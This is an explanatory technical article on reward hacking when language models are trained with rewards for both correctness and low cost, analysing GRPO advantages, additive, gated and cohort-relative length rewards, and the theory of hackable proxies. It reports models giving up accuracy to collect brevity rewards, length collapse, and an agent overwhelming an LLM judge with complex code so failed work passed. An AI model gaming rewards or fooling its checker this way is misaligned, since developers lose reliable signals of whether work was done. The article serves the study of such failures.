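# Reward hacking under efficiency objectives: correctness gates, relative cost rewards, and when they fail

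## How a reward for correctness and low cost can be exploited

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores rather than examples to copy. The model produces an answer, a program scores it, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method suits tasks where a computer can check the result, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with a key or running a program against a set of tests. Many developers now also reward efficiency, so that of two correct answers, the one with less text, fewer searches or a shorter running time scores higher. A model can then raise its total score through either correctness or efficiency. Sometimes the easiest way is to give a wrong answer that uses very little text, search or running time.

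### The training loop

One round of training starts from a prompt, such as a competition problem, and the model writes several complete outputs. *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sampled between 8 and 24 per prompt. Each output is an attempt (also called a rollout, trajectory or completion), and the attempts at the same prompt form a cohort (also called a group). An automatic checker, or verifier, determines which attempts count as correct. In the simplest scheme, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes for DeepSeek's models, a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and any other attempt earns 0. The pass rate is the share of the cohort that the checker accepts.

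A raw reward does not yet tell the training step what to do, because a 1 means little on a problem that the model always solves. Training therefore converts each reward into an advantage, a number for how strongly the update should make that attempt more or less likely. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a simple way to compute it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). According to Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, GRPO and an older method called PPO dominate current training. For attempt i in a cohort with rewards R₁ to R_G, the GRPO advantage is

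A_i = (R_i − mean of the cohort's rewards) / (standard deviation of the cohort's rewards)

If one attempt in a cohort of four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) in the correct attempt and lowers it for the others, with a limit on how far one step can move the model. Rarer outcomes get larger advantages, so if three of the four attempts had been correct, each success would have received +0.58 and the failure −1.73. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact numbers depend on a convention. With the sample standard deviation, which divides by three here instead of four, the first cohort gives +1.5 and −0.5.

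When all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt in that round. This harmless property of 0/1 rewards no longer holds once the reward includes cost.

### Why developers charge for cost

A reward for correctness alone does not discourage long reasoning. If another thousand tokens of checking slightly raise the chance of a correct answer, training favours them, so models produce many tokens that seem to do nothing. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by cutting recorded reasoning at many points and having the model answer 16 times from each cut. Across six open models and four groups of mathematics, science and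 coding benchmarks, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the point where measured accuracy first peaked. That figure is what a perfect stopping rule could save. Training should be expected to save less, because nobody knows during generation where the peak will fall.

Estimates of waste depend on how it is defined. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looked for the earliest step at which a trial answer matched the model's final answer, and found that 41–52% of the tokens came after it. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai and Yan, 2026) considered only correct solutions to mathematics problems and found that 61–93% of the steps, depending on model and benchmark, could be cut from the end with the answer still correct. This is the broadest of the three definitions, because when a model can solve an easy problem without reasoning, almost all of its reasoning on that problem counts as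 redundant.

Agents, meaning models that act through tools such as web search, waste calls as well as words. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 runs of two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of long tool-using tasks. A language model judged that 68.0% of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer, so this figure is less certain than the token counts. A wasted call also adds to later computation, because its result stays in the agent's context and the model processes it again on every later turn. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that models trained against a checker call tools more often than others. This is consistent with the idea that rewarding only correctness encourages unnecessary calls, though the comparison is between different models. Similarly, if a test suite checks only whether a program's output is right, a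 slow program earns the same reward as a fast one.

The usual response is to add a cost term, which lowers the reward as the model uses more tokens, tool calls, time or money. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial coding model whose training reward subtracts a penalty based on a weighted mix of thinking tokens, tool tokens, final-message tokens, number of tool calls and number of turns. The penalty grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so an extra tool call adds more to it on a quick fix than on a task that needs hundreds of calls. Cursor reports that the model learned useful habits from this penalty, such as making several tool calls in parallel.

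### Proxy rewards and two routes to hacking them

Developers want good work done without excessive compute, but they cannot score that. They instead score a measurable substitute, called the proxy reward, such as a checker's verdict and a token count. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the intended result gets worse or is not achieved.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the problem. A policy (a way of behaving) has an average reward J₁ under the true goal and J₂ under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), so that switching from π′ to π improves the proxy score but worsens the result. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning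 just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that, over the set of all randomised policies, some change in policy will raise one reward while lowering the other, unless one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem establishes that such a change exists but leaves open whether training will find it. The practical risk depends on how easy the change is to find, and a cost term tends to make it easier. Yang and colleagues observe that each component added to a reward gives a model another way to exploit it, and brevity is among the easiest things to learn in training.

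A model can hack a reward for correctness and low cost in two ways. In one, it gives up correctness to lower its cost. The checker correctly marks the attempt wrong, but the reward for low cost makes up for the lost correctness reward. *HMPO* (2026), a method for shortening reasoning, describes this as the standard danger of a naive length penalty, where very short, incorrect answers collect the length reward. The extreme case is length collapse, in which outputs become very short and accuracy falls sharply. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) reports two training runs with an explicit length penalty in which accuracy fell to zero and the outputs ended as truncated fragments.

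Milder cases are harder to notice. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) used a length penalty that began at 8,000 tokens and removed the whole reward beyond 16,000. The penalty cut average reasoning on the test set from 10,481 tokens to 4,012. Accuracy fell from 24.6% to 20.91%, below the 22.8% that the model had scored before any reinforcement learning. The new average was about half the length at which the penalty began, so the model shortened its reasoning much further than the rule required.

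The other route is false acceptance, in which the model produces work that takes few resources and the checker wrongly accepts it. This can happen without any cost term. In training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), an agent benchmark, an agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions. These overwhelmed the language model acting as judge, which then passed attempts that had not done the task. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same failure. Under a weak checker, the training reward rose sharply, while the score from a stronger panel of judges improved much less and then levelled off. Under a stronger checker, the two scores stayed close together. A cost term adds an incentive to exploit the checker, because faking the work convincingly usually takes fewer resources than doing it.

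The routes need different remedies. When a model gives up correctness for lower cost, the reward calculation already includes the information needed to stop it, so the designer only has to combine the verdict and cost in a better way. When the checker accepts a wrong answer, the verdict and low cost are the same as they would be for excellent work, so no way of combining them can separate the two cases.

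### The additive reward, worked through

The plainest way to combine correctness and cost is to subtract one from the other:

R = correct − λ × (tokens / limit)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, the limit is the longest output allowed, and λ (lambda) sets the weight on length. The reward is additive, so a model can earn either part without the other. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this independence makes extreme brevity a shortcut to reward.

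Suppose a model can answer an ordinary prompt in two ways. Careful reasoning is right 80% of the time and uses 0.6 of the token limit, so its average reward is 0.8 − 0.6λ. A quick guess is right 50% of the time and uses 0.05 of the limit, so its average reward is 0.5 − 0.05λ. Guessing has the higher average reward when 0.55λ exceeds 0.3, which happens when λ is above about 0.55. On a hard prompt with the same token use, where careful reasoning is right 10% of the time and a guess 2%, guessing has the higher average reward when λ is above only about 0.15, because 0.55λ then exceeds 0.08.

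| λ | Ordinary prompt: careful | Ordinary prompt: guess | Hard prompt: careful | Hard prompt: guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.495 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.485 | −0.08 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.01 |

In general, the threshold is the accuracy gained by working carefully divided by the extra cost of doing so. Careful work gains little accuracy on hard prompts for the same extra cost, so a model starts guessing on those first. The middle row of the table shows this case, which is hard to notice in practice. If nine prompts in ten are ordinary, guessing on all the hard ones lowers overall accuracy only from 73% to 72.2% and cuts token use by about 9%. These totals look like a successful efficiency improvement, even though the model no longer solves four-fifths of the hard problems it used to solve.

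Keeping λ below 1 does not prevent this, since both thresholds in the example lie well under 1. It does ensure that every correct attempt scores above zero and every wrong one scores zero or less, so no single failure can outrank a success. (A fixed penalty per tool call can break even that ordering if there are enough calls, which is part of Ye and colleagues' objection to additive penalties.) But training favours whichever strategy earns more on average, and a strategy that fails more often can still earn more if its failures incur only small penalties.

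This counts as hacking only if λ doesn't reflect the tradeoff the developer wants between accuracy and token use. A developer who did want that tradeoff would be right to prefer the guess. In most training runs, though, developers adjust λ until the outputs get shorter, without deciding how many wrong answers they would accept to save a given number of tokens.

GRPO strengthens the push towards guessing on hard prompts. In a cohort of two careful attempts and two guesses at the hard prompt, all four fail about 78% of the time (0.9² × 0.98²). With a 0/1 reward, those failed cohorts would provide no training signal, but with the additive reward the attempts still differ in cost, so the formula gives each careful attempt an advantage of −1 and each guess +1. λ cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. Even a λ far below 0.15 therefore trains the model towards guessing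 in most such cohorts. Cursor stopped dividing by the standard deviation because the division magnifies small differences in behaviour when all attempts are equally correct.

Wu and colleagues saw something like the predicted pattern. When they trained a small model only on prompts with a pass rate of at most one half, output length collapsed and accuracy fell on several mathematics benchmarks, whereas training on the easier prompts stayed stable. Their reward was 1 for a correct attempt within a target length and 0 otherwise, so the result doesn't directly test the additive arithmetic. But it suggests that training with few correct attempts is dangerous under more than one kind of length pressure.

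### Two defences and the evidence on them

A correctness gate applies the cost term only to attempts that the checker accepts, so a wrong answer gets no reward for being short. A cohort-relative cost reward compares an attempt's cost with those of other attempts at the same prompt, so an attempt is not penalized merely because its problem needs long work.

Recent training recipes use correctness gates and relative cost rewards. *FrogNano* (2026), a small coding agent, applies a length penalty only to completed, successful attempts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) compares the length of successful attempts with a reference length from their own cohort, but only where the pass rate is high enough. Adoption shows that engineers find these defences useful, but gives little evidence about when they fail.

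Mathematical analysis can establish which bad trade-offs a reward rule excludes, provided that its assumptions hold, and these usually include a reliable checker. Controlled experiments give the best evidence on cause because they change one part of the reward and keep the rest fixed, though most use small models and mathematics problems. Training runs with agents add real tools and real prices but seldom isolate a single change. Runs that reward fast programs demand the most from the checker, since a program that skips the work can run quickly and still pass a finite set of tests. Audits of speed-optimised code from finished systems can measure how often such programs pass, but they cannot show whether the training reward produced them.

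## Theory: what a correctness gate rules out and what it still allows

Suppose the checker accepts an attempt exactly when the attempt does the intended task. This rules out false acceptance, but a model might still give up correctness to save tokens. A correctness gate completely prevents the crudest version of this, in which the model abandons correctness altogether. The model can still increase its reward by becoming somewhat less accurate and using far fewer tokens, and the size of λ limits how much accuracy it can give up this way.

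### Forms of the gate

Let c be the checker's verdict (1 or 0) and x the share of the token limit that an attempt uses. The hard gate is

R = c·(1 − λx)

With the gate, a correct attempt scores between 1 − λ and 1, and a wrong one scores 0 at any length, whereas the additive reward scores wrong attempts differently depending on their length. In the earlier cohort of four failures at a hard prompt, every advantage is now 0, so the push towards guessing disappears. Correct attempts are only guaranteed to outscore wrong ones if λ is below 1. With λ = 1.5, a correct attempt that uses 80% of the limit scores −0.2, which is worse than a wrong answer.

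Some recipes pay a bonus for short correct attempts instead of charging for long ones:

R = c + λ·c·(1 − x)

Giving correct attempts a bonus of λ(1 − x) applies the same gate as a penalty, with a different weight. A correct attempt earns 1 + λ − λx, which equals (1 + λ)(1 − [λ/(1 + λ)]x). GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 1 + λ, so a bonus weight of 1 acts like a penalty weight of 0.5. The λ values in two papers therefore can't be compared without knowing which form each paper uses. The equivalent penalty weight, λ/(1 + λ), is always below 1, so no bonus weight can push a correct attempt below a wrong one.

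A third form multiplies the task reward R by a length score S that falls as the attempt gets longer. Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), the method that Li and colleagues propose, uses

R·S, with S = 1 / (1 + α × length / mean length of the cohort)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.33, an attempt of average length keeps about 75% of its reward. When the task reward is 0 or 1, this is a hard gate in different notation, since a wrong attempt scores 0 whatever its S and a correct one loses 1 − S.

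A soft gate reduces the cost term for wrong attempts but doesn't remove it. One example is the rule used for the model Kimi k1.5, which Li and colleagues list among earlier methods. A correct attempt gets a length term that runs from +0.5 for the shortest attempt in the cohort to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong attempt gets the same term if it is negative and 0 otherwise, so it is penalised for being long but gets no bonus for being short. Suppose all four attempts in a cohort fail, with lengths of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens. Their length terms are 0, 0, −0.25 and −0.5, so the update favours the two shorter failures and keeps some of the length pressure that a hard gate removes.

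### Why multiplying differs from adding

Li and colleagues call the trade of correctness for brevity under an additive reward a compensatory effect, and two propositions in their paper trace it into the advantage. Write μ_R and μ_S for the cohort means of R and S, and σ_RS for their covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Proposition 3.1 covers the additive reward:

(R + λS) − mean = (R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)

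The length part, S − μ_S, always enters with the same weight λ. It has that weight on a wrong attempt as much as on a correct one, and it keeps it when R is identical across the cohort and so provides no signal of its own. Proposition 3.2 covers the multiplied reward:

R·S − mean = R(S − μ_S) + μ_S(R − μ_R) − σ_RS

Here the attempt's own task reward, R, multiplies the length part, so that part is zero when R = 0. The last term is the same for every attempt, so it cannot change how they rank.

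A cohort of four shows the difference, with λ = 0.5 in the additive column:

| Attempt | R | S | R + 0.5S, minus mean | R·S, minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1 | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Correct, short | 1 | 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

With the additive reward, the short attempt scores 0.2 more than the long one, whether both are correct or both are wrong. The multiplied reward gives the short correct attempt 0.4 more than the long correct one, but scores the two wrong attempts equally. GRPO then divides each column by a single number, which changes the scale but not the order. Both propositions are algebraic identities, so they hold for any cohort, but they describe the pressure in one update and do not predict where training will end.

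The second identity also explains how gating can extend to graded rewards, such as partial credit or the score from a model that rates chat replies. A hard gate needs a yes or no, and a reply that scores 0.63 gives neither. A designer could charge for length only above some threshold, but this creates a cliff. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the length charge is 0.1. A reply of quality 0.59 keeps its 0.59, while a slightly better one of quality 0.61 drops to 0.51, so training discourages the improvement. Multiplication has no such jump. As R rises from 0 to 1, the weight on length rises smoothly with it. (In Li and colleagues' chat experiments, every threshold they tried did worse than training without a length term.)

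The extension is weaker than the original because, with graded rewards, a worse answer can outrank a better one if it is short enough. With 0/1 rewards, a wrong answer scores zero at any length. For example, a reply with R = 0.9 and S = 0.6 scores 0.54, while a reply with R = 0.7 and S = 0.8 scores 0.56. Under GR3 with α = 0.33, an extremely short reply beats one of average length if its quality is more than about three-quarters of the longer reply's.

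Li and colleagues set α to 0.33 for mathematics and code but to only 0.00133 for chat. At the chat setting, the extremely short reply must keep about 99.9% of the quality. Multiplication alone only guarantees that brevity is worth little when quality is close to zero, so on graded tasks much of the protection comes from a very small α.

### How much accuracy a model can still trade away

A gate compares single attempts, and in that comparison correctness always wins. Training still favours the strategy with the higher average reward, though. Let p be a strategy's chance of being correct. Under the hard gate, its average reward is p(1 − λx) if all its attempts use about the same share x of the limit. The cheap strategy therefore earns more than the careful one whenever

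p_cheap / p_careful > (1 − λ·x_careful) / (1 − λ·x_cheap)

In the earlier example, careful reasoning used 0.6 of the limit and a quick guess used 0.05. With λ = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.82/0.985, or about 0.83, so the model can raise its expected reward by guessing even if it loses one in six of its correct answers. On the ordinary prompt, where careful reasoning is right 80% of the time, guessing gives a higher expected reward if it is right more than about 67% of the time.

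| λ | Share of accuracy a guess must keep | Ordinary prompt (careful work: 80%) | Hard prompt (careful work: 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 75.6% | 9.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 66.6% | 8.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 52.8% | 6.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 33.7% | 4.2% |

The last two columns give the accuracy above which guessing is worthwhile. On the hard prompt, a guess is right 2% of the time, which is below this threshold in every row, so no λ up to 1 makes guessing worthwhile. Under the additive reward, a λ of about 0.15 was enough. The improvement is much smaller on the ordinary prompt, where a guess is right 50% of the time and guessing becomes worthwhile at a λ of about 0.66, compared with 0.55 under the additive reward.

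The gate helps so unevenly because it changes how much accuracy the model can trade for brevity. The additive reward lets the model give up a fixed number of percentage points, λ times the saving in x. At λ = 0.3 that is 16.5 points, which is enough to take the ordinary prompt from 80% to 63.5% and exceeds the hard prompt's entire accuracy. The gate instead lets the model give up a share of whatever accuracy it has, and the same share is many more correct answers at 80% accuracy than at 10%. A gate therefore mainly protects hard prompts. Where the model usually succeeds, the choice of λ matters far more than whether there is a gate.

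### Why some hacking always remains possible

Skalse and colleagues give the general reason why no gate can close this gap entirely. They call a proxy unhackable if switching from one policy under consideration to another never raises the proxy while lowering the true reward, or vice versa. A switch may still raise one and leave the other unchanged.

This requirement can be easy to meet when the list of policies is short. Suppose that λ = 0.3, the developer cares only about accuracy, and a model has three ways to handle the ordinary prompt. Careful work is right 80% of the time and earns an average gated reward of 0.656. Guessing is right 50% of the time and earns 0.4925 on average. Rambling until the token limit cuts the attempt off is never right and earns 0. Accuracy and gated reward rank the three in the same order, so the gated reward is unhackable on this list. Skalse and colleagues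 prove that for any finite set of policies that do not all behave identically, some unhackable proxy exists that neither copies the true ranking nor treats all policies alike.

A language model chooses its words at random, so it can mix behaviours in any proportion. A model that works carefully 70% of the time and rambles to the length limit otherwise is right 56% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.7 × 0.656, or about 0.459. If training moves this model to pure guessing, its reward rises to 0.4925 while its accuracy falls to 50%. This case is plausible because a model that often runs out of room on long problems behaves much like this mixture.

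The proof for randomised policies uses the same step. A policy that works carefully 62.5% of the time matches the guesser's accuracy, but it must do so about 75% of the time to match the guesser's gated reward. Any mixture between those two shares is more accurate than the guesser but earns a lower gated reward. Such a gap is avoided everywhere only if the two shares are equal for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies identically. The full theorem therefore allows two exceptions, a constant reward and a proxy that gives this identical ranking. The theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose proxy reward is within some margin of the best, however small the margin.

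This means that a gated reward with any positive λ is hackable for a developer who cares only about accuracy. A developer who also values saved tokens would need a reward that ranks every possible mixture of accuracy and cost as they would, and few developers could write down that ranking.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict", since it counts a trivial loss the same as a collapse. They suggest counting a reversal only when the true reward falls by more than some margin. By that measure the hard gate does well. With a perfect checker and λ below 1, a policy's gated reward is never above its accuracy and never below (1 − λ) times its accuracy. So if training moves from an old policy to a new one and the gated reward rises,

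new accuracy ≥ new gated reward > old gated reward ≥ (1 − λ) × old accuracy

A change that increases the gated reward can reduce accuracy by at most a fraction λ of its starting value. The argument uses only the start and end points, so the same limit applies to the total loss from a long series of small reductions. For the additive reward, the same reasoning limits the absolute loss to λ, which does not rule out accuracy falling to zero on prompts where it is already below λ.

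This bound applies to the average over the prompts the reward covers, so gains on common problems can offset a severe loss on a rare type. It also assumes that the average reward rises, which a noisy training run does not guarantee. A developer can still use the bound to choose λ. One willing to lose at most one correct answer in fifty could set λ to 0.02, although whether so small a penalty shortens responses depends on how the training method scales the advantage.

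### Why potential-based shaping does not help

There is an older theorem that seems to promise more. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked when a designer can add an extra reward without changing which policy is best. Their answer is to assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay for each step from s to s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

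where γ is the discount on future rewards. They also proved that any other extra reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the theorem, describes the classic failure. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. With a potential-based reward, the penalty for riding away equals the reward for riding back, so a full circle earns nothing extra.

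Without discounting, the shaping rewards along an attempt are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. The middle terms cancel when these are added, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). Every attempt at a prompt has the same start, and the theorem requires the potential at the end to be zero, so every attempt's total shifts by the same amount and the differences between strategies stay the same. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some learning methods, shaping rewards have the same effect as giving the learner different initial estimates. These rewards can change how quickly it learns, but not its target.

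A token charge written this way would use a potential equal to −λ times the share of the limit used so far, so that every token lowers it slightly. The charges along the attempt add up to −λx, as intended. But the potential must return to zero at the end, which adds a final reward of +λx. This cancels the whole charge and leaves only the correctness reward.

The theorem thus covers a token penalty only if the model later gets the full amount back. If a long and a short strategy are equally accurate and both are best, both remain best under such a penalty, so it cannot even break ties. A developer who adds a token penalty wants the best policy to change from the most accurate strategy at any length to one that also saves tokens. The theorem does not address how far the policy should move.

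The guarantee for potential-based bonuses requires the potential to end at zero, a condition that is easy to overlook. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for producing answers that differed from others in the cohort, and described the bonus as potential-based. In their derivation, however, the bonuses add up to the discounted diversity of the finished answer. That total differs between answers, so the potential does not end at zero and the guarantee does not apply.

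Their results are consistent with this reading. When they gave the bonus to all answers, outputs became extremely long and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth but left accuracy poor. Giving the bonus only to correct answers avoided both problems. Their bonus rewards variety rather than efficiency, but the gate works the same way, because wrong answers no longer receive the bonus.

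In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) apply the theorem to agents and state the end condition explicitly. They train a controller that decides when an agent should search, check its work or submit. They also prove that a bonus for a particular action can change which policy is best. A bonus for checking, for example, might encourage checks that serve no purpose. A penalty per tool call is a negative bonus, so it can make skipping a useful check the best policy. Yi and Song avoided the problem by rewarding only the final result, but a developer who wants cheaper agents can't do that.

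### When the gate rarely opens

Under a correctness gate, the cost term has no effect until the model starts to succeed. It can favour a short correct attempt over a long one only if both appear in the same cohort. Under GRPO, a lone success gets the same advantage whatever its length, because GRPO divides by the cohort's standard deviation. With eight attempts per prompt and an accuracy of 80%, almost every cohort contains at least two successes. At 10% accuracy about 19% of cohorts do, and at 2% only about 1%.

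Li and colleagues count this as a benefit, because length control stays weak while rewards are low and strengthens as the model improves. That is reasonable if accuracy will rise anyway. On very hard prompts, accuracy may not rise, since a cohort with no successes provides no correctness signal either. Hu and colleagues describe long stretches of training on difficult problems with little or no useful feedback. A gated cost term does nothing to shorten those stretches, and outputs can remain as long and use as much compute as they did at the start.

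The gate also gives failed attempts the same reward regardless of their length. On a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time, the tokens used in the other 90% of attempts don't lower the reward. A model that recognised a hopeless problem and stopped early would save the developer money, but under a hard gate it would get the same reward as if it had used the whole token limit and failed. An additive reward does encourage stopping early, but it equally rewards giving up on problems that the model could have solved.

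A soft gate such as the Kimi k1.5 rule penalizes long failures and gives short ones zero reward, which is meant to recover the useful part of that pressure. But the penalty also makes a quick failure preferable to a long attempt that might have succeeded. Li and colleagues report that training collapsed when they tried the rule, and they attribute the collapse to its additive form and the lack of a full gate.

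## Theory: what comparing attempts within a cohort does to the cost term

A correctness gate decides which attempts are penalized for length, but the developer still has to define what counts as long. A fixed budget works poorly when problems need very different numbers of tokens. DAPO, a training recipe that Li and colleagues list among earlier methods, applies no penalty until an attempt nears a set limit, then increases the penalty with every token up to a maximum. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, every successful attempt at a problem that needs 12,000 tokens gets the maximum penalty, while an attempt at a sum that needs 200 tokens can use another 2,000 and may get no penalty. The right budget also changes during training because the model changes.

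A cohort-relative cost reward doesn't need a budget. If the attempts at a prompt average 12,000 tokens, one of 11,000 counts as short, and nobody has to estimate in advance how hard the problem is. The drawback is that there is no absolute standard, so a useless check that every attempt repeats doesn't make any of them count as long.

### Three ways to measure relative length

Writing ℓ for an attempt's length, the Kimi k1.5 length term described earlier is

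T = 0.5 − (ℓ − ℓ_min) / (ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

Wrong attempts receive T only when it is negative. The rule that Arora and Zanette proposed in 2025 charges only correct attempts and measures length in standard deviations:

R = c·[1 − λ·sigmoid((ℓ − m) / s)], with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct attempts. The sigmoid keeps the result between 0 and 1, so one extremely long attempt can't dominate. GR3's multiplier, given earlier, uses the ratio of ℓ to ℓ̄, the mean length of the whole cohort.

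The table shows the three rules applied to two cohorts in which every attempt is correct. The sigmoid column lists the penalty before it is multiplied by λ, so higher values are worse in that column.

| Lengths | Kimi k1.5 term | Arora and Zanette charge | GR3 multiplier (α = 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000; 1,100; 1,200; 1,300 | 0.50, 0.17, −0.17, −0.50 | 0.21, 0.39, 0.61, 0.79 | 0.777, 0.760, 0.744, 0.728 |
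| 1,000; 2,000; 3,000; 4,000 | 0.50, 0.17, −0.17, −0.50 | 0.21, 0.39, 0.61, 0.79 | 0.883, 0.791, 0.716, 0.654 |

Dividing by the range or the standard deviation removes the size of the differences, so an extra 300 tokens in the first cohort is penalized as much as an extra 3,000 in the second. GR3 preserves the size of the differences, with a gap between the shortest and longest attempts of about 0.05 in the first cohort and 0.23 in the second.

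Li and colleagues argue that this matters because spread varies with difficulty. On an easy prompt, the model settles into one way of answering, so the lengths are similar and a few extra tokens bring a large penalty. On a hard prompt, the lengths vary widely, so each extra token adds very little to the penalty. A rule based on spread therefore penalizes extra tokens most where there may be least left to cut. The mean length also falls on easy prompts, but unlike the spread, it doesn't approach zero as the model becomes consistent.

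GRPO subtracts the cohort's mean reward, so in an all-correct cohort a plain penalty of λℓ/L, with L the token limit, becomes −λ(ℓ − ℓ̄)/L. A fixed penalty per token therefore already compares each attempt with the cohort average, and none of the three formulas is needed for that. They mainly change the size of the per-token penalty, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation then changes again.

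### When every attempt is correct, the weight cancels

Take the first cohort in the table, with the reward 1 − λℓ/L. Every attempt is correct, so the rewards differ only through length, and λ/L multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage:

A_i = [−λ(ℓ_i − ℓ̄)/L] / [λs/L] = −(ℓ_i − ℓ̄)/s

The mean length is 1,150 and the standard deviation is 111.8, which gives advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 (±1.16 and ±0.39 with the sample standard deviation). These advantages are the same whether λ is 0.3 or 0.003, so a developer who lowers λ to protect accuracy changes nothing in such a cohort.

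The formula for relative length hardly matters here either. Standardising GR3's four multipliers in the same way gives +1.36, +0.43, −0.47 and −1.32. GR3's smaller penalty for smaller differences in length, which distinguished it in the table, therefore disappears when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues remove all-correct cohorts from GR3's training data, which avoids the problem but discards the prompts where shortening is safest.

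All-correct cohorts are common. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight attempts at each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other produced both right and wrong answers. The remaining cohorts were either all correct or all wrong. With 0/1 rewards the model learns nothing from either kind, so Mu and colleagues proposed a relative length reward for the all-correct ones.

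The advantage gap between the shortest and longest correct attempts grows abruptly when a cohort goes from nearly all correct to fully correct. Suppose there are 16 attempts, λ is 0.3, the limit is 10,000 tokens, and the correct attempts run from 1,000 to 1,300 tokens. The gap is about 0.02 with eight correct attempts and about 0.04 with 15. With all 16 correct, the standard deviation no longer reflects the large reward difference between right and wrong attempts, and the gap rises to about 3.3 if the lengths are evenly spaced.

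Comparing attempts within a cohort can give a term with a small weight more effect than one with a much larger weight. *Learning When to Stop* (Ning, Kuo and Gomes, 2025) trained a small model to decide how long to reason. It penalised longer reasoning in all-correct cohorts with a weight of 0.0001 and rewarded it in other cohorts with a weight of 0.1. Under standard GRPO, the penalty separates the advantages of the shortest and longest of four evenly spaced attempts by about 2.7, while the reward separates them by 0.2 in a cohort with two correct attempts out of four.

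Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. This constant limits the cancellation, so it can also control how strongly the model learns to be brief. In the four-attempt example with λ = 0.003 and a limit of 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.00003. A constant of 0.000001 barely changes the largest advantage, but a constant of 0.0001 cuts it from 1.34 to 0.34.

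### Correct attempts with negative advantages

Once length lowers the reward of correct attempts, some of them can fall below the cohort average, and training then makes them less likely. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, derive the relevant formula for a gated reward with a charge of γ per token. If a share p of the cohort is correct and those attempts have mean length ℓ̄_C, a correct attempt's advantage before division by the standard deviation is

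A_i = (1 − p) − γ(ℓ_i − p·ℓ̄_C)

The first part is the credit for being correct, which shrinks as the pass rate rises. Dividing by the standard deviation can't change the sign, so a correct attempt has a negative advantage whenever the second part exceeds 1 − p.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, a different group from the one behind GR3, give an example with six attempts. Correctness alone gives rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Arora and Zanette's rule turns them into 0.73, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, 0, because the correct attempts are 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens long. The mean is now 0.255, so the third attempt is 0.055 below it. With the population standard deviation of 0.301, its advantage is −0.18, and with the sample version of 0.329 it is −0.17. Before the length charge it was +1.00 or +0.91. (The paper's figures of 1 and −0.17 mix the two conventions, but the sign flips under both.)

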